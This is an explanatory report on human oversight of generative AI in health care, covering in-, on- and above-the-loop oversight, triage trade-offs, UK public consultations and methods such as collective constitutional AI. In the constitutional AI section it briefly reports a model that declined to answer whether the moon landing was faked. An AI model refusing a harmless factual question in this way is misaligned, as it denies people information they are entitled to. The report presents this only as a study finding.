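# Human oversight of generative AI in health care, and how it can keep these systems to community values

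## What does it mean to oversee health AI on a community's behalf?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or speech in response to a request. Most older medical AI instead returns a fixed kind of result, such as a risk score or a label on a scan. Most generative systems in health care run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text. Developers train an LLM to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then adjust its answers using feedback from human raters.

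Human oversight of a health AI system is any arrangement that lets people check, correct, limit or stop it. Overseeing it on a community's behalf means doing this according to what the people whose care it affects consider important or unacceptable, including where they disagree with one another.

Doctors began using generative AI tools before anyone had settled how to supervise them. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five general practitioners in the UK routinely use them, and that there is little guidance on which tasks the tools suit or how health services should evaluate and govern them.

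### Five uses

An invented patient can show the uses that matter most for oversight. She is 58 and has high blood pressure. An ambient scribe, a tool that records the consultation and drafts the clinical note, is used at her appointment, and her doctor corrects the draft and signs it. (Scott and colleagues cite studies in which scribes cut documentation time by up to a quarter.) A week later she writes to the clinic that her ankles have swollen since she started a new tablet. An LLM drafts a reply, and a nurse reads it, changes a line and sends it. Her doctor, unsure whether to lower the dose or switch drugs, asks another LLM for advice and gets several options with references. The patient may never learn that her doctor consulted it.

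On a Sunday night, a woman feels a tightness in her chest and asks a chatbot whether it can wait until Monday. No clinician sees the exchange. Scott and colleagues place patient-facing tools last in their five-phase adoption plan, partly because a chatbot can give confident, personal and inappropriate advice to someone without the training to judge it. When her tablets run out, she requests more, and a system asks her about side effects, checks her record, and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. So far, only a few pilots let software renew prescriptions this way.

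### Why one approval is not enough

Regulators have much less basis for predicting what an LLM will do than what a blood pressure cuff will do. A cuff does one thing, and a regulator who has tested one has a fair idea of what the next will do.

Generative AI's output is open-ended. Evaluators can count how many of a predictive tool's outputs are right or wrong. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) contrasts this with generated text, whose quality is subjective and depends on context, and which can be biased in its tone or framing. An AI scribe's note could be accurate in every line and still leave out that the patient can't afford the new tablet, and evaluators wouldn't find that omission by checking the note against an answer key.

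An AI system's behaviour also varies with wording and setting. Scott and colleagues list inconsistent answers to the same question as a known risk, and warn that good performance on one task does not carry over to others that look closely related. So a chatbot that does well on textbook descriptions of chest pain may do worse when a frightened person describes it in half a sentence.

Developers can change what a system does through unannounced updates, so a single evaluation is limited evidence of how the system will behave with patients six months later. For high-risk tools, Scott and colleagues describe one approach, which is to freeze the tool, test it in a trial, and test it again after any substantive change. This makes the tool more like a fixed device, but it holds back improvements as well as faults.

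Device regulation covers only part of health AI. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats some decision-support tools as medical devices but exempts AI scribes that only document, and its remit over consumer-facing tools was still undefined when Scott and colleagues wrote. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated, unlike diagnostic AI in radiology. Much of the checking therefore falls to the people who run and work with these systems.

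### In, on and above the loop

This checking is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that the American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, is more exact. It defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary, and it concentrates on intervention while the system is running. This definition fits a person at a screen better than it fits the people who decide whether a clinic should have the system at all, who may matter more to a community.

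A common scheme, which *Let Me Take Over* traces to the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, sorts overseers by where they stand. Take prescription renewal:

- A doctor who approves each renewal before it takes effect is *in the loop*.
- A pharmacist is *on the loop* if the system issues renewals by itself while she watches, steps in when needed and takes the cases it escalates (passes to a person because they meet set conditions).
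- A board that decides which drugs the system may renew, and for whom, and that can withdraw it, is *above the loop*. The guidelines call this position "human-in-command". *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* explains it as managing the system's overall operation, including its wider effects on society.

One service can fill all these positions at once, and AMIA in effect asks for that. It proposes placing qualified people with real power at the point of care, in the body that approves tools, in monitoring after deployment, and in a "design loop" where clinicians and patients help shape the tool before and during use.

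*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements for hospitals, and states that "human" there refers to staff rather than patients, who remain stakeholders in design and evaluation. This is realistic, since a patient can't sit beside the pharmacist and watch other people's prescription renewals. But it means that a community will mostly act from above the loop or through the design, and that its wishes will affect the daily checking only if somebody turns them into rules that staff can apply.

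### Which community

"Community" can mean at least four things here, and they soon diverge. It can mean the patients of one clinic, or everyone a health service covers, including people who never use a chatbot but wait in the emergency department behind patients it sent there. It can also mean a people, such as Māori in New Zealand, with its own institutions and a claim to make its own decisions as well as give an opinion. Or it can mean a profession, such as medicine or nursing, whose members share codes and long experience of what goes wrong.

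Defining a community locally doesn't settle who speaks for it. In *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health*, a study from a diabetes prediction project, participants wanted engagement to start from existing relationships with members, organisations and leaders whom residents trusted. That's sensible advice for building trust, but the best-connected organisations may not speak for the most isolated residents.

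Medical professionals are the easiest community to consult because they are already on site. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives a reason to consult more widely. Judging how well an AI performs requires stating the values to judge it by, and the paper sees AI as a chance to state those values openly instead of leaving them to medical professionals alone. Finding out what different publics want takes research, and their answers don't always match what clinicians expect.

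### How a correct system can still be contested

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that a model would still carry values even if it stopped inventing facts, because people put values into it at every stage of building and using it.

Their plainest example, which is hardly AI, is a short equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to help decide who qualifies for a transplant and how much of a drug is safe. People chose whose data to fit the equation to (mostly Black and White participants), what to aim for (accuracy against directly measured kidney function), and which cut-offs trigger decisions. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result by whether the patient was Black, which proponents had introduced to improve accuracy. From 2020, major hospitals challenged the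 adjustment, arguing that it could delay transplant eligibility and treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended an equation refitted without race, to balance accuracy against equity. Better measurement alone could not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides wanted different things from the equation.

Human values can enter LLMs at more points. Developers select the training text and remove some of it. Human raters then shape the answers, and there may be few of them. Yu and colleagues note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, relied on about 40 contractors. After that, anyone who writes the instructions can steer the result. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy with no known cause for his height, and told it to answer in turn as his endocrinologist, his insurer and his parents. JournalFeed's *Medical AI* points out that it argued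 for growth hormone as the endocrinologist and against it as the insurer.

Part of that disagreement is about facts and definitions. The boy's hormone test peaked at 8, which is below the normal range in the US but within it in many other countries. The authors attribute at least as much of the disagreement to how each party weighs two years of daily injections against a possible 2 cm of height.

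Decision analysis, a method that entered medicine in the 1950s, distinguishes probabilities from utilities. A probability is the chance that something happens, and a utility is how much it matters to somebody if it does. Better data improve estimates of probability, but a clinical recommendation also needs utilities.

Chatbot triage illustrates the distinction, here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a clinic's chatbot, and 20 of them need emergency care. The clinic can choose between two chatbot settings, one more cautious than the other.

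| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital (of 20) | 19 | 16 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 4 |
| Other users sent needlessly (of 980) | 200 | 50 |
| Users sorted correctly (of 1,000) | 799 | 946 |

Setting A finds three more emergencies and costs 150 more needless trips, which is 50 trips for each extra emergency found. Write *m* for the harm of a missed emergency and *n* for the harm of a needless trip. Setting A does less harm overall when *m* + 200*n* is smaller than 4*m* + 50*n*, that is, when *m* is more than 50 times *n*. (This assumes that harms simply add up. In a crowded emergency department the two-hundredth needless visitor may do more damage than the first.)

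Medical research can estimate how often a missed emergency ends in death and how long a crowded department keeps other patients waiting. It can't determine how many wasted nights and ambulance bills equal one missed heart attack. Comparing accuracy doesn't settle the choice either, because B sorts far more users correctly while A misses far fewer emergencies, and choosing between those measures is itself a value judgment. Parents in a city with a hospital nearby might want A. People who live two hours from the hospital and pay for the ambulance might want B, or might want A all the more because they can't easily come back if things get worse. A better model could make the choice easier. One that found 19 emergencies with 50 needless trips would beat both settings, but as long as a model makes errors, somebody has to choose which errors to prefer.

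Clinicians don't agree about such choices either. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) began with a talk on the difficulty of queuing patients when clinicians bring different values to deciding who should go first.

The clinic in the invented example at least knows that it has a setting. An LLM's balance between caution and restraint may result from its training and instructions without anyone having chosen it. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such built-in preferences in their preprint *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, using 50 dilemmas. Each had two medically reasonable answers that favour different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go. They put every case ten times to each of 12 models and once to each of 25 physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no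 more than 70% of the physicians chose the same answer. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

Since each physician answered once, the study can't show that an individual doctor would waver more than a model does. Most of the models also had priorities within the range the physicians showed. The worry is about scale. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can sometimes find another doctor, while a health service that installs a single model gives everybody the same priorities. (The comparison group was also a profession, which is only one of the communities with a claim.)

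Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, adds a weaker hint that the choice of model matters. When no patient preference was stated, four models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommended treatment from 2.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. The preprint tested only two cases, and nobody checked the models' ratings against a clinician's.

### Two ways to fail

Diligent, well-trained overseers who act quickly can still steer a system towards something its users never wanted if they apply the wrong standard. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) identifies conditions for this in mental health support, where LLMs remain products whose commercial targets favour sustained engagement over the friction that effective psychological help involves. Even a team that checked such a chatbot perfectly against its engagement targets could make matters worse for users.

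Oversight can also apply the right standard and still have no effect. The EDPS gives the example of the UK exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In a clinic, a reviewer may have formal authority but too little time to read the output, or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Such oversight is nominal, meaning it exists formally but rarely changes how the system affects patients.

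Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. Suppose the residents around the invented clinic hear the evidence and choose setting A, and the clinic adopts it. If the nurse who reviews the chatbot's conversations doesn't see them until the next morning and can't call anyone back, the patient with the missed heart attack is still at home. If she can review the conversations in time and call patients back, but the hospital's finance office chooses the setting, she will be effective at enforcing a trade-off that the residents never made.

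## What do communities want from health AI, and how is it found out?

The residents around the invented clinic were asked to choose between two settings of a particular chatbot. Researchers usually ask about something much broader, such as AI in health care as a whole. The method they pick affects whose views they collect and how much those people know when they answer.

### Ways of asking

In a poll, researchers ask a large sample of people the same short questions. An open call for evidence invites anyone to send written answers. In a focus group, a researcher leads a discussion among a handful of people, who often share some experience. Deliberation gives members of the public time to learn about an issue, hear experts and discuss it before they give a view. A citizens' jury is a form of deliberation in which a small, varied group hears evidence over several days and then makes recommendations.

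| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Hundreds or thousands of people, chosen or weighted to match the population | Little or nothing | How common a first reaction is |
| Open call for evidence | Anyone who hears of it and decides to reply | Background notes, on top of what they already know | Which concerns and arguments exist, but not how common they are |
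| Focus group | A few people, often with something in common | A short introduction and some examples | Why people in that position think as they do |
| Deliberation | Dozens of people, picked to be varied | Expert talks, examples and one another's arguments | What a mixed group will accept once it knows more |
| Citizens' jury | Usually a dozen to a few dozen people | Several days of evidence on one set question | Recommendations with reasons |

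The methods for finding out what communities want from health AI overlap. For example, in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) held eight "dialogue groups", a modified kind of focus group, to find out what Australians thought of an AI symptom checker.

Sample size affects how precisely each method can measure public opinion. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* reports a March 2026 poll of 2,093 UK adults. In a random sample of that size, a percentage will usually be within about two points of the true figure. In a random sample of 78 people, the size of the main UK deliberation, the margin would be about 11 points, so percentages would be too imprecise to be of much use.

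A group of 78 is much better at revealing objections. If one person in twenty holds an objection, a random group of 78 has only a 2% chance of including nobody who holds it. Much smaller groups are more likely to miss objections. Six people with a learning disability took part in one of the UK projects described below. A random group of six would have about a 25% chance of missing an objection held by one person in five.

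The case for teaching people about AI before asking what they want from it is that many know little about it. In 2022, the research company BritainThinks studied views of AI governance for a UK government body and found that participants' low familiarity with AI made it hard for them to say what governance they expected. It held seven online focus groups, gave participants a week of individual activities, and then held seven more groups.

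NICE, the body that issues guidance on treatments to the National Health Service (NHS), goes further in its NICE Listens programme. Participants question experts who disagree with one another, deliberate, and draw up recommendations. Outside contractors run the sessions to keep them as independent of NICE as possible. In August 2026 NICE named AI as the next topic.

### The UK's National Commission

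The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare runs the biggest recent programme of this kind. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye specialist and professor of regulatory science, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner (GP) and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. They lead a core group, which takes advice from working groups on government departments, the devolved nations, health systems and technology.

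The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has not yet responded in full. One recommendation is staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and must qualify for wider permission.

According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Most of them will have answered surveys, since the deliberative workshops, focus groups and call for evidence add up to 865 participants and responses. Those three methods gave people room to explain their views.

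#### The workshops

Ipsos ran the deliberation for the Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner. In March and April 2026, 78 people from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff took part in three workshops, held partly online and partly in person. An interim report gives the number as 75. Participants heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed what regulators should prioritise. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as UK-wide, though none of the three places is in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

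Participants in Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI regulation in healthcare* put accuracy first. They generally said that a tool should be "at least as good as the relevant clinician", with the condition "given enough time in a real-world setting". If the phrase about time describes the clinician, as seems likely, this standard is demanding, because a tool could outperform a hurried doctor at the end of a long clinic and still not meet it.

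The standard of "at least as good as the clinician" also doesn't specify whether a clinic may accept more missed emergencies or more needless referrals. Suppose that a nurse with enough time would find 17 of the 20 emergencies in the clinic's example and send 100 other people to hospital needlessly. Of the clinic's two chatbot settings, the cautious setting A finds 19 emergencies but makes 200 needless referrals, while setting B makes only 50 needless referrals but finds 16 emergencies. Neither setting matches the nurse on both counts.

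The researchers drew five principles from the discussions. According to the MHRA's summary, these include that accuracy is the public's top priority, human oversight is a critical condition for using AI, regulation should be proportionate to risk, and AI should not result in worse care for any group. The last principle could conflict with the first. A triage tool might be more accurate than a nurse across all patients but less accurate than a nurse for those who speak little English. A regulator who took the last principle literally would reject this tool, even though it would be approved on overall accuracy alone.

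Under proportionate regulation, participants accepted lighter requirements for administrative tools than for tools that help to diagnose, as long as both had robust oversight. They also wanted regulators to keep monitoring the tools once they were in use and to be able to step in. They valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

#### The focus groups

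A group that mirrors the population will contain few people from any small minority. The MHRA therefore commissioned a coalition of health charities to speak to people whom standard deliberation may underrepresent. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* draws on three two-hour online workshops that the coalition held in March 2026 with 26 people: 11 young people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The participants discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and diagnostic AI.

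All three groups broadly supported AI in health care if it came with safeguards, and all wanted it to support professional judgement rather than replace it. They were strictest about different things:

- People with a learning disability set red lines around high-stakes decisions. They wanted a much stricter limit on error than the other groups did and clear proof of safety, and they warned that one serious mistake could easily undo trust. They also wanted explanations and consent processes simple enough to use.
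- Unpaid carers doubted that AI could pick up emotional context. They feared a two-tier service, and wanted another way in for people with complex needs or no easy access to digital services. They disagreed among themselves about how much speed to give up for reassurance.
- Young people worried that a service under pressure would use AI as a shortcut. They objected to undisclosed AI and to private companies' involvement, and expected proper governance to be in place before a tool spread widely.

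Six people can't speak for everyone with a learning disability, but the limits they set are a good reason for a clinic to consult its own patients with learning disabilities before it installs a triage tool. A poll showing majority support would hide objections like theirs.

#### The call for evidence

The Commission's open call ran for about six weeks from 19 December 2025 and drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. It produced the sharpest disagreement in the programme. Most patients and members of the public (77%) thought the current rules too loose or somewhat loose, while most industry respondents (65%) thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More health professionals thought the rules loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), but healthcare providers leaned the other way, with 48% finding them restrictive and 38% loose.

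The 77% describes only the patients and members of the public who answered. They chose whether to reply and could skip any question, so they may well be more worried than most. The question's wording also makes the figures harder to interpret. MHRA (2026) reports that the question asked respondents how they would rate the framework's impact on innovation, but each answer option included a reason. "Too loose" was paired with "risks patient safety", and "too restrictive" with "stifles innovation", so neither option suited someone who thought the rules were both slow and unsafe.

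Majorities in every main group, including industry, called the current framework insufficient on clinical evidence (57% to 65%) and on monitoring products after they reach the market (61% to 68%). So a good many companies seem to find the rules both hard to get through and too weak on evidence. On transparency, 54% of industry respondents and 83% of patient and public respondents called the framework insufficient. The two groups were furthest apart on data governance and privacy, where 82% of patient and public respondents found it insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents.

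They also differed on remedies. Most industry respondents wanted significant reform without a complete overhaul, while patients and the public split almost evenly between significant reform (34%) and starting again (35%).

### What people mean by "human oversight"

People in nearly all of these studies ask for human oversight, and they use the phrase for different things.

Communities often want a person to make the decisions. Patients and members of the public who answered the call for evidence expected a clinician to check and validate clinical decisions that involve AI. A December 2025 survey of 2,214 UK adults for the Commission described the same uses of AI with and without human oversight. Respondents found every use less acceptable without oversight, and acceptability fell most for the riskier clinical uses. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical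 AI When Clinicians Still Involved* (2026) reports a similar result from a US survey, in which a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, though accuracy mattered more than any other feature.

Others mean *a person to talk to*. The young people, carers and people with a learning disability wanted to be able to reach a human and to opt out of AI where they needed to. The carers' worry about emotional context is another reason to want a person to talk to, since a doctor who silently approves a chatbot's correct answer does not address it. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a British survey about AI in general, found that 65% would be more comfortable if they could appeal an AI decision to a human. An appeal needs someone who will listen and can change the result.

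People also want *a person who answers for harm*. Participants in the National Voices workshops put accountability for harm ahead of technical explanations of how a system works. A US survey, *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), found that 66.0% of the public would hold the physician responsible for an error in care delivered with AI, compared with 57.3% of physicians. Physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor (43.8% against 32.9%). Respondents to the UK call for evidence mostly wanted manufacturers, health services and clinicians to share responsibility, but disagreed about who should be liable for harm.

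A service can provide one of these without the others. Suppose a doctor approves a batch of prescription renewals each evening. The doctor makes the decisions and may answer for mistakes, but a patient whose ankles have swollen has nobody to talk to. If the clinic adds a helpline, the patient can talk to someone, but the helpline staff can't change a renewal. The clinic could advertise either arrangement as human oversight. If a poll offers "with human oversight" as an option without saying what the human does, the clinic can't learn from the poll which arrangement its patients had in mind.

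Sorting overseers as in, on or above the loop helps only partly here. The scheme groups overseers by their relation to the system, but these patients care about how the person they can talk to relates to them, so that person has no fixed place in it.

### Where groups disagree

In a Health Foundation survey, 80% of NHS staff supported using AI for patient care, compared with 54% of the public. Staff may know the tools better, or they may expect to gain more from them through reduced paperwork. Either way, a hospital that treats its clinicians' views as the community's will probably overestimate support.

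Public feeling about AI in health care differs by sex, age and income. The King's poll asked people which feeling about AI in clinical care came closest to their own. Responsible AI UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS* (2026) reports that 39% chose anxiety about whether it is safe and accurate, 24% chose concern that it would make health care feel less human, and only 28% chose one of the two positive answers. Anxiety about safety and accuracy was the choice of 46% of women and 31% of men. Chance would very rarely produce a 15-point gap in a sample the size of this poll's.

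Young adults use AI chatbots heavily but tend to be wary of AI in health care, so use can't be taken as a sign of support. In the King's poll, 88% of people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI chatbot, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in the Health Foundation's annual survey, whose 2025 wave covered 8,000 members of the public, people aged 16 to 24 tended to be less supportive of AI in health care and more worried about its safety and quality, as did women and people with lower or less secure incomes.

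Support for AI also depends on the kind of care. NHS North East and North Cumbria surveyed residents and held community forums, and found strong support for AI that assists staff with administration and diagnosis, but wide opposition to it in mental health, end-of-life care and paediatrics. The December 2025 survey found the least support for AI in triage and in deciding who gets priority, which is what the invented clinic's chatbot does. A national rule that sorted tools only by the physical harm an error could cause would miss some of these objections, since people may object to AI in end-of-life care even when it makes no mistakes.

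People also disagree about who should oversee these systems. NatCen found that adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies, while those 55 and over preferred government or independent regulators. In a US patient survey by CHAI, a coalition that promotes standards for health AI, no single institution won overwhelming trust, and respondents preferred a mix of independent nonprofits, health systems and federal regulators. CHAI also found that telling patients about AI does not build trust by itself, and can reduce it if nobody explains who oversees the system and what protects the patient.

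#### Accuracy or explanation

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from asking about different settings. NatCen asked the British public about AI in general, and people preferred explainability, meaning how well people can understand an AI system's decisions, when they had to trade it against accuracy. Van der Veer, Riste and Cheraghi-Sohi reported that jurors in earlier UK citizens' juries favoured accuracy in health care but not in other settings.

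The two results are consistent, because explanations are more useful for some decisions than for others. Someone an AI system turns down for a job can use the reasons to appeal or to do better next time, while someone having a stroke mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly. But many health care decisions, such as who waits longest for an operation, are more like the hiring decision, and people might want reasons for those even if that made the system somewhat less accurate.

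Generative AI complicates the choice between accuracy and explanation, because an LLM can give an explanation for almost any answer, as GPT-4 did for both sides of the growth hormone case. Jurors who accepted less accuracy in return for an explanation presumably wanted one that reflected how the system reached its result, and good writing is poor evidence that an explanation does this.

### Who frames the question

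Participants in a deliberation know more about the subject than poll respondents do, but the organisers choose what they learn and discuss.

The questions in the UK workshops covered the aims of regulation, the trade-offs among accuracy, speed and equity, what makes a regulatory approach trustworthy, and which safeguards would build public confidence in AI. These are reasonable questions for a body that advises a regulator, but they largely assume that the NHS will use AI, so it's unsurprising that participants answered with conditions. Members of the Commission helped design the research, and the organisers invited them to observe the in-person sessions. The people writing the recommendations could therefore hear the arguments first-hand, though some participants may have spoken more carefully with them in the room.

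The Commission also leaned towards adopting AI. The government plans behind it commit the NHS to becoming the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and the call for evidence asked how to improve the rules so that the NHS has "fast access" to safe and effective AI. It did not ask which uses the NHS should rule out, although some respondents used the free-text boxes to question whether AI belonged in certain settings at all.

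In 2023, an Australian citizens' jury considered a more open question. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes asking 30 adults in which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors spent 18 days on the question, the last three together in Sydney. They didn't reject AI, and their first recommendation was an independently governed charter and framework for its use in health care. Because they were free to say no, their conditional acceptance is stronger evidence than it would be if they had only been asked for conditions. However, the question covered only detection and diagnosis, which limits how far the findings apply to chatbots or scribes.

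The same organisers could test quite cheaply whether framing affects the results. They could give half the groups an opening question that allows them to refuse the AI and the other half one that assumes it will be adopted, then ask everybody the same questions before and after the sessions. If both halves reached the same conclusions, critics would have much less reason to object to who set the agenda.

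### How much of this is about generative AI

Most of this evidence concerns AI in general rather than generative AI. The 78 workshop participants, the people who answered the call for evidence, and the people NHS North East and North Cumbria consulted gave views on health AI as a whole, which includes software that reads scans. NatCen and BritainThinks asked about AI across society. The UK juries on accuracy and the US liability survey came before ChatGPT. Frost and colleagues' symptom checker has a similar purpose to the invented clinic's chatbot, but a symptom checker can run on fixed rules or scores without generating any text.

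The exceptions are narrower in scope. National Voices presented its groups with an AI scribe alongside two other kinds of tool. The King's poll covered chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the December 2025 survey included questions about using LLMs for health advice. These surveys provide a good deal of information about who uses generative AI and how much they trust it, but less about choices specific to it, such as how cautious a chatbot should sound or what a scribe may leave out of a note.

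Some general findings should still carry over, because the wish to reach a person or to know who is responsible for harm doesn't depend on how the software works. But the accuracy standard fits a scribe's note less well than a scan-reading tool, whose results evaluators can compare with a radiologist's case by case.

### Stated views and actual use

Much of this research also asks people to imagine systems they have never encountered. A rapid review for the Commission screened 503 papers and included 32 UK studies of public attitudes. Most of these studies used hypothetical scenarios, and many had small or unrepresentative samples.

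People have already started using chatbots for health, before a framework is in place. In the King's poll, 72% had used an AI chatbot for some purpose, and one person in seven had used one for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. The main reasons were convenience and curiosity, and a quarter said they did so because they were waiting too long for NHS services. King's Health Partners (2026) reports that 76% of people in the same poll wanted official approval of health AI, even if that delayed its arrival.

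The poll doesn't show that people say they want caution and then behave otherwise. One in seven (about 14%) and 76% add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. Even people in both groups need not be inconsistent. A woman with a tight chest on a Sunday night can think that somebody ought to have approved the chatbot and still type her question into it, because it is the only thing that will answer before Monday. Her use shows that she preferred the chatbot to her other options, but it doesn't show that she is content with it as it is.

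Users' own reports of benefit have a similar limit. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 59% said it had been good for their physical health. When the poll asked about the public in general, 36% thought chatbots were good for physical health and 33% thought them bad. Users may be more positive because experience corrected an exaggerated fear, or because people who found the advice useless gave up early and people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured never found out. People aged 18 to 24, who use chatbots heavily, were the most likely to report harm, and 25% of them said that using AI for health had been bad for their mental health.

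Willingness also depends on who offers the tool. The Health Foundation found that around three-quarters of the public would be happy to book hospital appointments through the NHS App, while 49% would use it for AI-generated advice on non-urgent problems and 32% would not. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that, in the same survey, 38% expected AI to improve the quality of care and 19% expected it to make care worse.

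In the December 2025 survey, trust in consumer LLMs for health advice was fairly low, but it was significantly higher when the NHS or a health professional provided the AI. The NHS could gain that extra trust by putting its badge on a model people already use at home, without changing the model. Patients would then rely on checks they assume the NHS has made.

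## How are a community's values built into a working system?

A patient who trusts a chatbot because it carries the NHS badge is relying on someone to have made the software follow the public's wishes. Several organisations usually share that work, and a value can be added or lost at any of the points below.

| Where a value can enter | Who usually decides | What an outsider can check afterwards |
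|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The developer | The text, if it is public. Whether the model follows it is harder to test |
| Training data and human feedback | The developer and its contractors | Mostly the behaviour of the finished model |
| Scoring rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) | Physicians whom a developer or research team recruits | The criteria and the scores, if they are public |
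| Instructions at deployment | The company selling the product, or the health service | The wording, if it is public, and the answers before and after a change |
| Guardrails (rules or filters that stop a system from giving certain outputs) and escalation rules | The developer, the seller and the health service | The cases that triggered a rule. Finding the ones it missed means reading the rest |
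| Purchasing terms | The health service and the supplier | Whatever the contract lets the buyer see |

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review most of these stages in *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* and want health care's stakeholders to guide models throughout. These stakeholders include patients, who want help managing a disease, and insurers, who want to examine records before authorising anything. Asking for a model "aligned with stakeholders" does not specify whose wishes it should follow when patients and insurers disagree.

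### Rules written by the public

Some developers write their specification as a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a training method called constitutional AI, in which one model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the main model more likely to give the kind of answer that was picked.

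In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules online and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

The researchers then had to choose among the rules. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A rule with 95% and 40% would score 0.38. The researchers chose the cut-off only so that the selected rules would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which had 95.

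*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds that the public can debate constitutions more easily than the choices of crowdworkers, but it describes the collective version as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects minorities more than that description suggests, because either group can block a rule it dislikes. This also excludes contested rules, even though a clinic mostly needs guidance on contested matters.

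The team trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and scored about the same on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

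These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. The method also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The study's moderators removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. They would probably also have removed "A person must decide when the stakes are high", since training can't provide a nurse to take the case. A written specification can therefore deliver some of what the public wants, such as honesty or plain language, but much of what people mean by human oversight has to be added later.

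### Training data and local adaptation

PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, shows how data and local rules can adapt a model to a place. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, developed it with the government. According to IDRC's *Scaling health care access*, women typically enrol at their first antenatal visit, then receive messages about what to expect and can text back questions.

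Jacaranda's model, UlizaMama, takes its medical content from national health guidelines and its language from mothers, because Jacaranda trained it on millions of their real conversations. According to MIT Solve, the service handles more than 15,000 questions a day. The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health* reports that the model answers in English and Swahili, and that trained nurses join the conversation if the system identifies a risk. Heavy bleeding is one of the danger signs the system checks for, according to the Global Health Network.

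A mother who asks whether she can eat avocados therefore gets an answer in her own language that fits Kenyan guidance, which a general chatbot may not offer. But supplying data for the service is not the same as deciding its purpose. ITU says the service's messages aim to influence behaviours associated with better health, such as attending antenatal care. Most mothers may well share that aim, but the health system and Jacaranda set it. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* says that Jacaranda still largely runs the Kenyan service, which reaches about 40% of the country's pregnant women.

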